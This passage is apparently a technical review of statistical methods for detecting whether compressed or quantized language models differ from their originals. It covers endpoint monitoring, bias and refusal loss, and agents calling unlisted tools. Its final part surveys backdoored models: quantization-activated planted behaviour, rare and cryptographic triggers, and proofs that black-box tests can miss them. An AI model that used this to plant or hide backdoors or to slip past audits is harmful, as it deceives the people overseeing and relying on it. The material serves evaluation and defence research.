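Another kind of sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose a tied prompt returns each of two tokens half the time, and the user suspects that a change would make one of them appear 90% of the time. The user starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 whenever that token appears and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 whenever the other does. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the model never changes, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.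 Six appearances of the suspected token in a row at the start would raise an alarm, since 1.8 to the sixth power is about 34.

The drawback is that the score falls while the model is unchanged. After 100 requests it would typically be so low that, if the model then changed, it would take almost 90 identical answers just to bring the score back to 1. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

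### Watching real APIs

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Observation totalled 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hours. Hourly tests at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. The team instead compared each 24-hour window with the previous one and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

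This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed, because there was no independent record to check against. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier alarms. Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

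A threshold of 1.0 is probably too high to catch ordinary quantization, so a provider could have switched to 4 bits without setting off the alarm. The threshold requires log-probabilities to move by 1 nat on average. Lu and Ni's 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a KL of 0.047 nats per token, which corresponds to logit changes with a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats and an average size of about 0.25. The comparison is rough because $S$ gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones, and their log-probabilities may move more.

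Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a method that needs only one token.

The border-input test produced the only confirmed detection. Chauvin and colleagues used it on 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Together AI confirmed one of the eight in its public changelog, where it reported redirecting requests for Mistral-7B to a newer model with 14 billion weights. Two others may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The confirmed change replaced a whole model, so neither field study has a verified example of detecting quantization.

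## Does a larger shift mean a worse model?

Two compressed copies of a model can differ from the original by the same amount and still have very different abilities. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats per token on grade-school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate. The copy made with magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the copy made with Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs each weight multiplies, gained 4.8 points. A large enough shift nearly always makes a model worse, but among mildly compressed copies the size of the shift is a poor guide to which one is better.

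The flip rate counts every changed token equally. If "so" becomes "therefore", the solution can still be right, but if the model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, the error may carry into every later step. Teacher forcing hides these consequences because it restores the original model's text after each token.

### Ranking 69 compressed copies

People choosing among compressed copies of a model often use KL instead of benchmarks because it takes less computation. Nikolić and colleagues tested this practice on 28 public copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. The copies stored between 1.9 and 9.8 bits per weight. The team tested each copy on coding, instruction following, tool calling, mathematics and general knowledge, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. They left general knowledge out of Qwen's average because the model, even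 uncompressed, often wrote out its reasoning when the scoring software required a single letter.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the scores with each copy's KL on Wikipedia text. The correlation is −1 if the copy with the larger KL always scores lower, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Copies compared | Qwen (95% interval) | Devstral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
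| All | −0.72 (−0.89 to −0.39) | −0.86 (−0.95 to −0.68) |
| High KL | −0.80 (−1.00 to −0.29) | −0.94 (−0.99 to −0.81) |
| Low KL | 0.00 (−0.53 to 0.54) | −0.24 (−0.63 to 0.33) |
| Score at least 99% of the original's | −0.07 (−0.55 to 0.47) | −0.23 (−0.63 to 0.29) |

The strong correlation across all copies comes mainly from the badly damaged ones. Nikolić and colleagues found no reliable relationship among the copies that people would consider using.

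The cutoffs between low and high KL, 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, were chosen so that the correlation below them was not significant, which makes the third row partly true by construction. The fourth row avoids that problem but includes only copies with nearly equal scores, which weakens any correlation. The intervals are also wide enough to allow a moderately strong relationship.

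Noise in the benchmarks may be part of the explanation. Two publishers each released a copy of Devstral in the same 6-bit format, and both copies had a KL of 0.0027, but one scored 0.711 and the other 0.697. This gap is two-thirds of the range of scores across all 16 low-KL copies of Devstral. Either it is due to chance, in which case the benchmarks can't rank these copies reliably either, or it is a real difference that doesn't show up in KL.

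Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the distance measure, including perplexity, the share of matching top tokens, the median and extreme values of KL, longer texts, and KL measured only on the model's responses. In the low-KL groups, none had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with the benchmark score. Total variation was not among the 14, but it would probably have done no better, because it closely follows the share of top tokens that change.

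KL is still useful for rejecting damaged copies. Every Devstral copy with a KL above 0.12 scored 0.672 or less, and every copy below that threshold scored at least 0.683. The worst copy, with a KL of 3.5, scored 0.089. The same threshold wouldn't work for Qwen, where two copies just above 0.12 scored 0.706, almost the same as a copy with a KL of 0.045.

### How many answers change, and in which direction

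To explain these results, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote the accuracy change as a product. If $V$ answers out of $N$ change between right and wrong, and a share $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

Suppose 100 answers out of 1,000 change, each from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The score stays the same if 50 of them improve, falls by 2 percentage points if 40 improve, and rises by 2 percentage points if 60 do.

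In the low-KL groups, KL correlated with $V$ at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but its correlations with $f$ were weak and not significant (−0.14 and −0.41). Across all copies, the correlations with $f$ were much stronger (−0.70 and −0.86), so heavier compression changed more answers and also made a larger share of the changes harmful. This fits the earlier calculation, in which gains and losses cancelled less completely as the noise grew.

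KL on individual problems was hardly more informative. For five low-KL copies of Qwen, average KL was only 8 to 22% higher on coding problems the copy failed than on those it solved. Nikolić and colleagues also compared another Qwen copy with each of the five on the problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

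They suggest that code tolerates changes well because many different programs can do the same job, whereas a small change in a mathematical solution can spoil every later step. The low-KL Qwen copies provide some support for this, as KL correlated at −0.51 with scores on visual mathematics problems when the model reasoned before answering. But this was one of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so the correlation could be due to chance.

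### Rare images and pruned networks

A model can also keep its average score while getting worse on particular kinds of input. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for images that pruning affects in this way. Separately trained networks disagree on some images even without pruning, so the researchers compared populations of pruned and unpruned image classifiers instead of single networks. They called an image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common label among the pruned networks differed from the most common label among the unpruned ones.

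For example, if 18 of 30 unpruned networks label an image "fox" and 19 of 30 pruned networks label it "dog", the image is an exemplar. Finding exemplars doesn't require the correct labels, so an exemplar isn't necessarily a new mistake. The work was early evidence that compression disproportionately affects rare and underrepresented inputs.

### Bias can change while the bias score stays flat

The 21% figure in the section on accuracy comes from Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They tested five quantized copies, four at 4 bits and one at 8, of each of ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The roughly 85,000 questions came from 13 datasets. Four of the datasets ask for free text, which a separate language model, Llama Guard 3, labelled as harmful or harmless. The other nine offer fixed options. In one of these, BBQ, the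 questions they used give too little information for an answer, so the unbiased choice is that it can't be determined.

Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of responses flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% flipped on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge. On two of the other free-text datasets, Llama Guard was often wrong when it flagged a change in bias. Numerical noise may also have caused some of the flips in long conversations.

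Quantization can reduce biased responses about one demographic group while increasing them about another. Averaged over all the quantized models, biased responses on BBQ fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. Averaged over the copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Hua and colleagues describe the most extreme changes, a fall of 14.1% and a rise of 18.6%, as occurring within the same model, but their detailed results show that the fall came from a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B and the rise from a copy of the smallest model. The difference between the groups within Qwen 2.5 14B is therefore about 17 points, rather than the 33 implied by the extremes.

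Overall bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of the comparisons at 8 bits and in 9 to 13% at 4 bits. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

### Refusals can disappear while perplexity barely moves

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantized only the attention cache of 11 models, leaving the weights unchanged. They used 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure is the share of refusals lost, meaning requests that the uncompressed model refused but the compressed one answered.

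With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but a perplexity check would have caught this, because its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose to 31. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. The bit width at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 bits for Qwen to 2 bits for Gemma, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

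Xu and colleagues argue that refusals depend on a few directions in the model's internal activations, whereas perplexity reflects an average over all of them. Damage to those directions can therefore remove refusals without much effect on ordinary text. In Qwen-2.5-7B the damage was mostly at the start of the network, and keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%.

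The measure counts only refusals that turn into answers, so it would rise even if equally many answers turned into refusals. This limitation could matter for Mistral's 15.2%, but not for a loss of 90%. Both changes can occur in the same model. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 2.0%, and also answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. An overall refusal rate would combine these two failures, which could partly cancel out.

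The serving software matters too. In a simulation, Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a uniform 8-bit cache. In the vLLM engine, it lost 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3% with another.

### An agent can make more errors and still finish the task

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested quantized agents on simulated customer-service tasks, which require calling software tools. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B on 456 attempts at telephone-support tasks:

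| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools not on the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per attempt | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Attempts that ran out of permitted errors | 5 | 46 |

Nearly all the unlisted tools were ones only the customer could use, such as one that switches a phone to airplane mode. The share of calls to unlisted tools doubled, but the completion rate barely changed because the benchmark permits ten failed calls per attempt. After at least one failed call, the agent still completed the task 55% of the time at both precisions.

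When the team counted every attempt with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The team recalculated this from saved logs, and an agent working under the stricter limit might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the 4-bit version would be a poor choice where errors are harmful or irreversible.

Quantization significantly increased errors in only two of ten combinations of model and task type. One was the Gemma case, and the other was Qwen-3.5-27B on telephone support, where errors rose only from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls. The damage to Gemma was also easy to repair. When a prompt reminded the agent of its tools after each failed call, unlisted calls fell to 2.9% and the 4-bit version completed 71.3% of its tasks.

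### Splitting results by topic, language and behaviour

A checker can find hidden damage by calculating the statistics separately for each topic, language and behaviour that matters. For example, the same 4-bit Gemma agent's error rate doubled in telephone support but rose only from 1.8% to 2.2% in retail tasks, a change small enough to be chance.

Behaviours need separate tests because one can stay the same while another gets worse. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a 4-bit model still followed explicit instructions well but complied with more harmful requests and gave more deceptive answers. Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others, so no quality score could replace a safety test.

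General statistics on confidence and entropy also did not separate Kadadekar's dangerous copies from the rest, although this check covered only 17 versions of six models, including the uncompressed originals. However, a screen based on how the models worded their refusals flagged all ten copies that had kept their quality but lost refusals, and it cleared 23 of the 45 copies. Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same copies, so it may work less well on others.

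*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so the tests should include both harmless and harmful requests to detect a change in either direction.

Languages are harder to compare. Ferrara used 40 prompts in each of eight languages, but the prompts in each language were about the nationality associated with it. A larger change in Arabic than in French could therefore come from the subject rather than the language. Asking the same questions in every language would separate the two, provided the translations are good. Someone checking only whether compression has changed the Arabic answers doesn't need translations, because the original and compressed models are given the same Arabic prompts.

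### Why the tests should include free writing

Short tests can miss failures that appear only when a model writes at length. Ferrara asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. The rate was 25 points lower for a 2.8-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B than for the original, although the copy's scores for refusals and multiple-choice bias changed by less than 3 points.

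In 26% of its answers, the copy just repeated the opening it was supposed to continue, so its lower score did not simply mean that it had become more prejudiced. Among the answers that did continue the article, it challenged the stereotype only 3 points less often. Bonsai-27B, a version of the same model retrained to work at 1 bit, continued the article but endorsed the stereotype 20 points more often. A drop in one score can therefore reflect different failures, and a checker has to read some of the answers to tell which.

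The short tests did flag the three copies with the largest losses among answers that continued the article, but through changes in other behaviours. In a separate policy article, Ferrara recommends that safety evaluations include sustained writing in more than one language.

Grading free text introduces its own errors. In Ferrara's study, two language models were used as judges, and a person checked 80 of the English answers. After weighting, 47% of answers challenged the stereotype by the person's grades, compared with 76% and 63% by the judges' grades. Comparing the original model and its compressed copy under the same judge removes a constant error, but not one that changes with compression. For Gemma-4-31B at 2.2 bits, the drop was 27.6 points under one judge and 9.8 under the other.

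### Twenty subgroups, one false alarm

Each extra subgroup is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a checker tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level and compression has affected none of them, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

provided the tests are independent. Overlapping groups, such as Arabic questions and medical questions, can make the chance higher or lower. The average number of false alarms is one in any case.

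The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A group's result then needs a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests are related. Keeping the same power requires about 2.2 times as many questions per group, according to the sample-size formula in the section on accuracy.

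Testing subgroups separately can still take fewer questions than testing overall accuracy. Suppose one of 20 equally large groups loses 5 points of accuracy, the others lose nothing, and 10% of answers switch between right and wrong. Overall accuracy falls by 0.25 points, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 99,000 questions. Testing each group separately with the Bonferroni correction would take about 530 questions per group, or 10,700 in total. The advantage disappears if the loss is spread evenly, because each test must then detect the same small loss using only one group's questions.

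Hua and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes it reports. The checker sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

then reports that change and every one with a smaller p-value. With 20 groups the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, the procedure reports two changes, while Bonferroni reports only one. In the bias study, the correction reduced the share of significant changes from 17.8% to 11.4%.

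A checker can also retest only the flagged groups, using new questions. If both tests use the 5% level, an unaffected group will fail both only 0.25% of the time. But if each test has 80% power, the two together will detect only 64% of real changes.

None of these corrections helps with a group that nobody tested, so planted behaviour needs separate treatment. They also don't make it safe to pick out the largest change after seeing the results. The extreme figures for short people and men came from a search over many groups and models, and would probably be smaller on new questions.

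### Should a replacement match even when the change helps?

Someone who replaces a model with a compressed copy may want the same answers as before, including the mistakes. Felicio's examples are systems that reuse stored answers, regression tests that compare a model's output before and after an update, and speculative decoding, where the two models' outputs need to match. In all of these, a change can be harmful even if it improves the answer. If a company has stored half its answers from the original model and generates the rest with the copy, two customers with the same question may get different replies.

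The argument also applies to safety tests run only on the original model, because a higher average score doesn't show how the compressed copy would do on them. Even an improvement can make old results misleading. When Hua and colleagues ranked models from least to most biased on FMT10K, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen 2.5 3B from fifth place to first. A buyer who relied on the original rankings could have chosen the wrong model.

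However, requiring a close match to the original model would reject some good copies. Such a rule would accept or reject both of Felicio's pruned copies, although one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the highest-scoring Qwen copy had six times the KL divergence of the closest copy, though its lead may be due to noise in the benchmark.

The right test therefore depends on what the copy is for. If its answers must agree with the original's, or if nobody will repeat the safety tests, any shift beyond the noise floor is a reason for concern. Someone choosing a model for a particular job should compare scores on that job, and can accept a copy that answers differently from the original.

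## Can these statistics expose a dormant backdoor?

These statistics usually can't expose a dormant backdoor. Comparing a compressed model with its original reveals planted behaviour only if the test includes the trigger and the two models respond to it differently. If both models have the same backdoor, their outputs match on triggered and ordinary inputs alike. A rare trigger also barely changes averages over a test set, however harmful the behaviour is. The main exception is planted behaviour that compression itself activates, with no other trigger needed. A comparison can catch this if the test prompts elicit it.

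### When both models have the backdoor

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained two image classifiers with a simple backdoor. One sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and the other recognised German traffic signs. Both learned to give one fixed answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. Pandey and Ye then quantized the classifiers:

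| Classifier | Precision | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images that got the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Photographs | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Photographs | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% |

Neither figure changed at 8 bits. Comparing the 8-bit traffic-sign classifier with its original would show almost no difference on ordinary images. Adding triggered images wouldn't help, because both models give the planted answer to nearly all of them. The flip rate would stay near zero, and total variation probably would too.

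Accuracy could still reveal this backdoor if the reference set contained triggered images with correct labels. Both models would get nearly all of them wrong, so the change in accuracy between them would be about zero. But the checker could detect the backdoor from either model's low score, without comparing the two.

### When compression switches the behaviour on

Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but show planted behaviour once quantized. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) studied how to repair such models, and its measurements also show what comparing the two versions would find. Depending on the planted behaviour, the quantized models inserted a brand name into their answers, refused harmless requests, or complied with harmful requests that the original refused.

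Such a model would pass any test of the full-precision version, so the checker has to test the same file that people will use, in the same number format and preferably on the same serving engine. Ferrara gave a regulatory reason for auditing the version that ships, and this is a security reason.

The full-precision model is a useful reference because it doesn't show the behaviour. One small Qwen model never named a fast-food chain in its answers to ordinary instructions before quantization, but did so in 22% of them afterwards, averaged over three number formats. At that rate, 13 ordinary prompts give a 96% chance of at least one such answer. A checker who reads the two models' answers side by side would probably notice the difference.

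The planted behaviour is harder to find when it affects only certain requests. Another tampered version of the same model complied with no harmful requests before quantization and with 82% of them after. A reference set of exam questions would miss this change because it contains no harmful requests. If the checker adds some, the measured change is large. Under teacher forcing, it should appear in the first few tokens of the reply, where the original starts to refuse and the compressed copy starts to comply.

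General accuracy is a weak indicator of a dormant backdoor. In one set of tests, the planted behaviour appeared on 0% of the relevant prompts before quantization and 68% after, while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell from 64.5% to 63.4%. A paired test with enough questions could detect a loss of 1.1 points, but ordinary 4-bit quantization can lower accuracy by about as much. Blagojevich and Sunderland's untampered 9B model lost 0.95 points in one 4-bit format.

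Even a large difference in refusal rates wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model. Kadadekar found that ordinary quantization lowered some small models' refusal rates by as much as 68 percentage points. Such a difference is enough reason to reject the compressed copy as unsafe, but it isn't enough to determine the cause.

Seo and colleagues found that, on harmless prompts, quantization changed the internal activations of tampered models more than those of clean models in the settings they examined. Using this as a test would require knowing how much quantization changes the activations of a clean copy of the same model, and someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually has no clean copy.

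### When compression weakens the backdoor

In the 4-bit photograph classifier, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.0%. The original and 4-bit models therefore disagree on some triggered images, which a comparison of their outputs could detect. But the 4-bit model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 38 points, and this change would dominate every statistic.

Answers changed more often on ordinary images than on triggered ones. At least 38% of the ordinary images must have received a different answer, because that many more were wrong. At most about 9% of the triggered images can have received a different answer, since both models gave the planted answer to at least 90.8% of them. A checker who looked for a pattern among the images with changed answers would find relatively few with the white square.

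An alarm in this situation would be correct, because the model has become much worse, but it would give no information about the backdoor. The drop to 91% also does not make the model safe.

### How far can a rare trigger move an average?

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, and two compressed models, one with the backdoor and one without, behave identically on every other input. If the checker compares each with the same reference model, how much can the results differ?

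Total variation lies between 0 and 1 for every input. The backdoor can therefore change it by at most 1 on the triggered inputs, and it changes nothing elsewhere. An answer is either right or wrong, so the same argument holds for accuracy:

$$\left|\overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{backdoor}} - \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{clean}}\right| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad \left|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{backdoor}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

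The bar means an average over the test inputs. If the checker averages over tokens instead, $\varepsilon$ is the share of token positions that the trigger affects.

The limit for ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is twice as large. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be its confidence. Then ECE can be written as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\left|\sum_{i \in b}(y_i - c_i)\right|$$

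Each answer adds a number between −1 and 1 to its confidence group: its correctness (1 or 0) minus its confidence. A trigger can change both the answer and the confidence, which removes one number from a group and adds another to a different group. Each of these two changes moves ECE by at most $1/N$, so the limit is $2/N$ per triggered input and $2\varepsilon$ in total when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs are triggered. For example, if a right answer with 30% confidence becomes a wrong answer with 99% confidence, the two groups change by 0.70 and 0.99, and ECE can move by $1.69/N$. This limit assumes that the groups have fixed boundaries. If the groups instead hold equal numbers of answers, moving one answer can push others across the boundaries, so the limit is higher.

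| Share of inputs with the trigger | Largest effect on accuracy | Largest effect on mean total variation | Largest effect on ECE | Random prompts for a 95% chance of one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 point | 0.01 | 0.02 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 3,000,000 |

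These are best cases for the checker because they assume the compressed model behaves completely differently from the reference on every triggered input. If both models have the backdoor, it has almost no effect on total variation, even when every input contains the trigger.

Restarting an unchanged model can shift its average output distribution measurements more than a rare backdoor trigger does. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor can add at most 0.0001 to mean total variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured restart noise of 0.0014 to 0.0075 in one 4-bit copy, which is 14 to 75 times larger.

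That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the number of answers that differed from the original's changed by at most two out of 2,400 across restarts. But two answers are still 0.0008 of the total, eight times as much as the trigger could contribute.

More questions would reduce the sampling error, but the number needed is impractical. If compression changes the correctness of 3% of answers, the sample-size formula for the paired accuracy test gives about 19 million questions to detect a loss of 0.01 percentage points with 80% power. Only 30,000 random prompts are needed for a good chance of including the trigger once. Reading the answer to one triggered prompt is therefore a far better way to find the backdoor than looking for a change in an average.

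### Three million prompts for one trigger

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If each prompt contains the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

The same calculation also gives an upper limit on how often the trigger appears. If 3,000 random prompts produce no bad behaviour, and the checker would have recognised it, the checker can be 95% confident that the trigger appears in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, and whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can use it in every request.

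Many triggers would almost never appear in a random sample. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined a publicly available model that drops its safeguards only when two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. A trigger could also be a random string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so even if every test prompt contained one chosen at random, the checker would need more than 600 billion prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

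A test must include the trigger to expose the backdoor, but that may not be enough. If the planted behaviour is subtle, such as a slight political slant, someone reading the answer might see nothing wrong. Comparing it with the reference model's answer would help, but only if the reference model doesn't have the same backdoor.

### Maxima, percentiles and KL

Averages dilute rare events, so a checker might look at the largest value instead. Suppose one of 10,000 prompts contains a trigger, and total variation on that prompt is 0.98. That prompt adds less than 0.0001 to the mean, but the maximum is at least 0.98, and the checker can inspect the prompt that produced it.

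The maximum can expose a backdoor only if at least one test prompt contains the trigger. Otherwise, the largest value comes from an ordinary prompt and is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. Ordinary compression also produces some large changes, especially at 4 bits and below, so the checker may have to read many harmless cases before finding the one caused by the backdoor.

Percentiles are less sensitive than the maximum to a single extreme value. The 99.9th percentile of 10,000 values is roughly the tenth largest, so one extreme value moves it up by only one place in the ranking and hardly changes it. To affect this percentile much, the trigger would have to appear in at least about one prompt in 1,000.

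Unlike total variation, KL divergence has no upper limit on any single input. If the reference model is almost certain of a token and the compressed model gives that token a probability of one in ten billion, the KL divergence at that position is about 23 nats. If this happens at one position in 10,000, it adds 0.0023 nats to the mean. That is roughly ten times the noise floor Lu and Ni measured for an unchanged model. The largest possible effect on total variation, by contrast, was well below total variation's noise floor.

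So KL can in principle reveal a single triggered input that mean total variation would hide. But the same 0.0023 nats is only about a twentieth of the 0.047 that Lu and Ni measured for ordinary 4-bit quantization, so someone checking only the mean would probably attribute it to rounding. And although KL has no upper limit, it is close to zero even on triggered inputs if both models give the planted answer.

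### Limits on any test that uses only answers

The calculation so far covers particular statistics, and a cleverer analysis of the answers might do better. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on how much better. The paper's evaluator tries to estimate one model's risk in use from its answers, where risk is the average harm per request on a scale from 0 to 1.

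The trigger appears in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs but in at least a share $\delta$ of real requests. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered requests. There are two possible models, one safe and one unsafe, and they give identical answers unless the trigger appears. If the evaluator sends $m$ random test inputs, then for at least one of the two models

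$$\text{average error in the estimated risk} \geq \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The last factor is the chance that none of the $m$ inputs contains the trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models give exactly the same answers, so no analysis of those answers can tell the models apart.

For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input out of 10,000 but in one real request out of 10, and a backdoored model's answers are completely harmful when triggered and harmless otherwise. The true risk is then 10% with the backdoor and 0 without it. With 1,000 test inputs, the chance of missing the trigger is 90%, and the formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. This bound, from Srivastava's proof, is about half the real limit. An evaluator who hasn't seen the trigger can only guess a value between 0 and 10%, and a guess of 5% is wrong by 5 points either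 way.

A second theorem covers an evaluator who chooses each prompt in light of the earlier answers. Here the construction scatters the triggers at random, so no prompt is more likely to contain one than any other. The error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

This theorem shows that clever questioning can't find randomly scattered triggers faster than luck would. But the risk that the evaluator can't measure is tiny, because such triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. In the same example, the error would be at least 0.002 percentage points. The first formula is more worrying because it allows for a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use.

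A reference model doesn't remove these limits. The safe and unsafe models give the same answers on untriggered prompts, so comparing either one with the reference produces the same distances.

Both theorems depend on the unsafe model matching the safe one perfectly when the trigger is absent, and Srivastava says that they describe worst-case models, not typical ones. Real backdoors can be much less precise. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), language models learned a backdoor that was supposed to respond to a particular writing style, but on average it fired on 76% of inputs in that style and 18% of inputs without it. Someone who read the answers to 16 untriggered prompts like these would have about a 96% chance of seeing the backdoor fire at least once. The theorems show that passing a test can't rule out every backdoor, but a test may still catch a badly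 made one.

### Backdoors that rely on cryptography

Cryptography can make a backdoor's trigger practically impossible to find, even for an evaluator with unlimited time to send prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious developer could add a backdoor to any machine learning model by using a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer verify who sent a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that activates the backdoor.

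If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody who can only query the model can detect such a backdoor in any practical amount of time, even with a clean copy for comparison. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding such an input without the key means forging a signature. All the distances in this report would therefore be zero on every input a checker could construct.

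They also proved a stronger result for one restricted type of model, which learns from randomly generated features. A developer who controls the random numbers used to train such a model can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. They describe this as a proof of concept, and it does not show that every large language model could hide a backdoor from someone who inspects its weights.

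Srivastava proves a related result for a trigger that is absent from essentially all test inputs but present in every real request. The result holds only if the evaluator cannot compute the secret function that checks for the trigger, because an evaluator who could compute it could easily make a triggered input.

Kaneko shows that the most common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. An attacker usually installs a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, some with the trigger and the planted answer and some without. The model has to learn the rule that separates them. If it can, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too by running the same training.

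Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the secret rule depended on a single position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models followed the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, the model and the defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

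This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an attack that someone noticed, but it doesn't help find the first example. Kaneko states that working out a trigger's rule is a separate problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

### Five detectors before and after quantization

Researchers have designed many tests for backdoors, but there is very little evidence on how well they work on compressed models. Pandey and Ye ran five of them on their two image classifiers at each precision. The tests detected the backdoor in 2 of 10 attempts at full precision, none at 8 bits and 1 at 4 bits.

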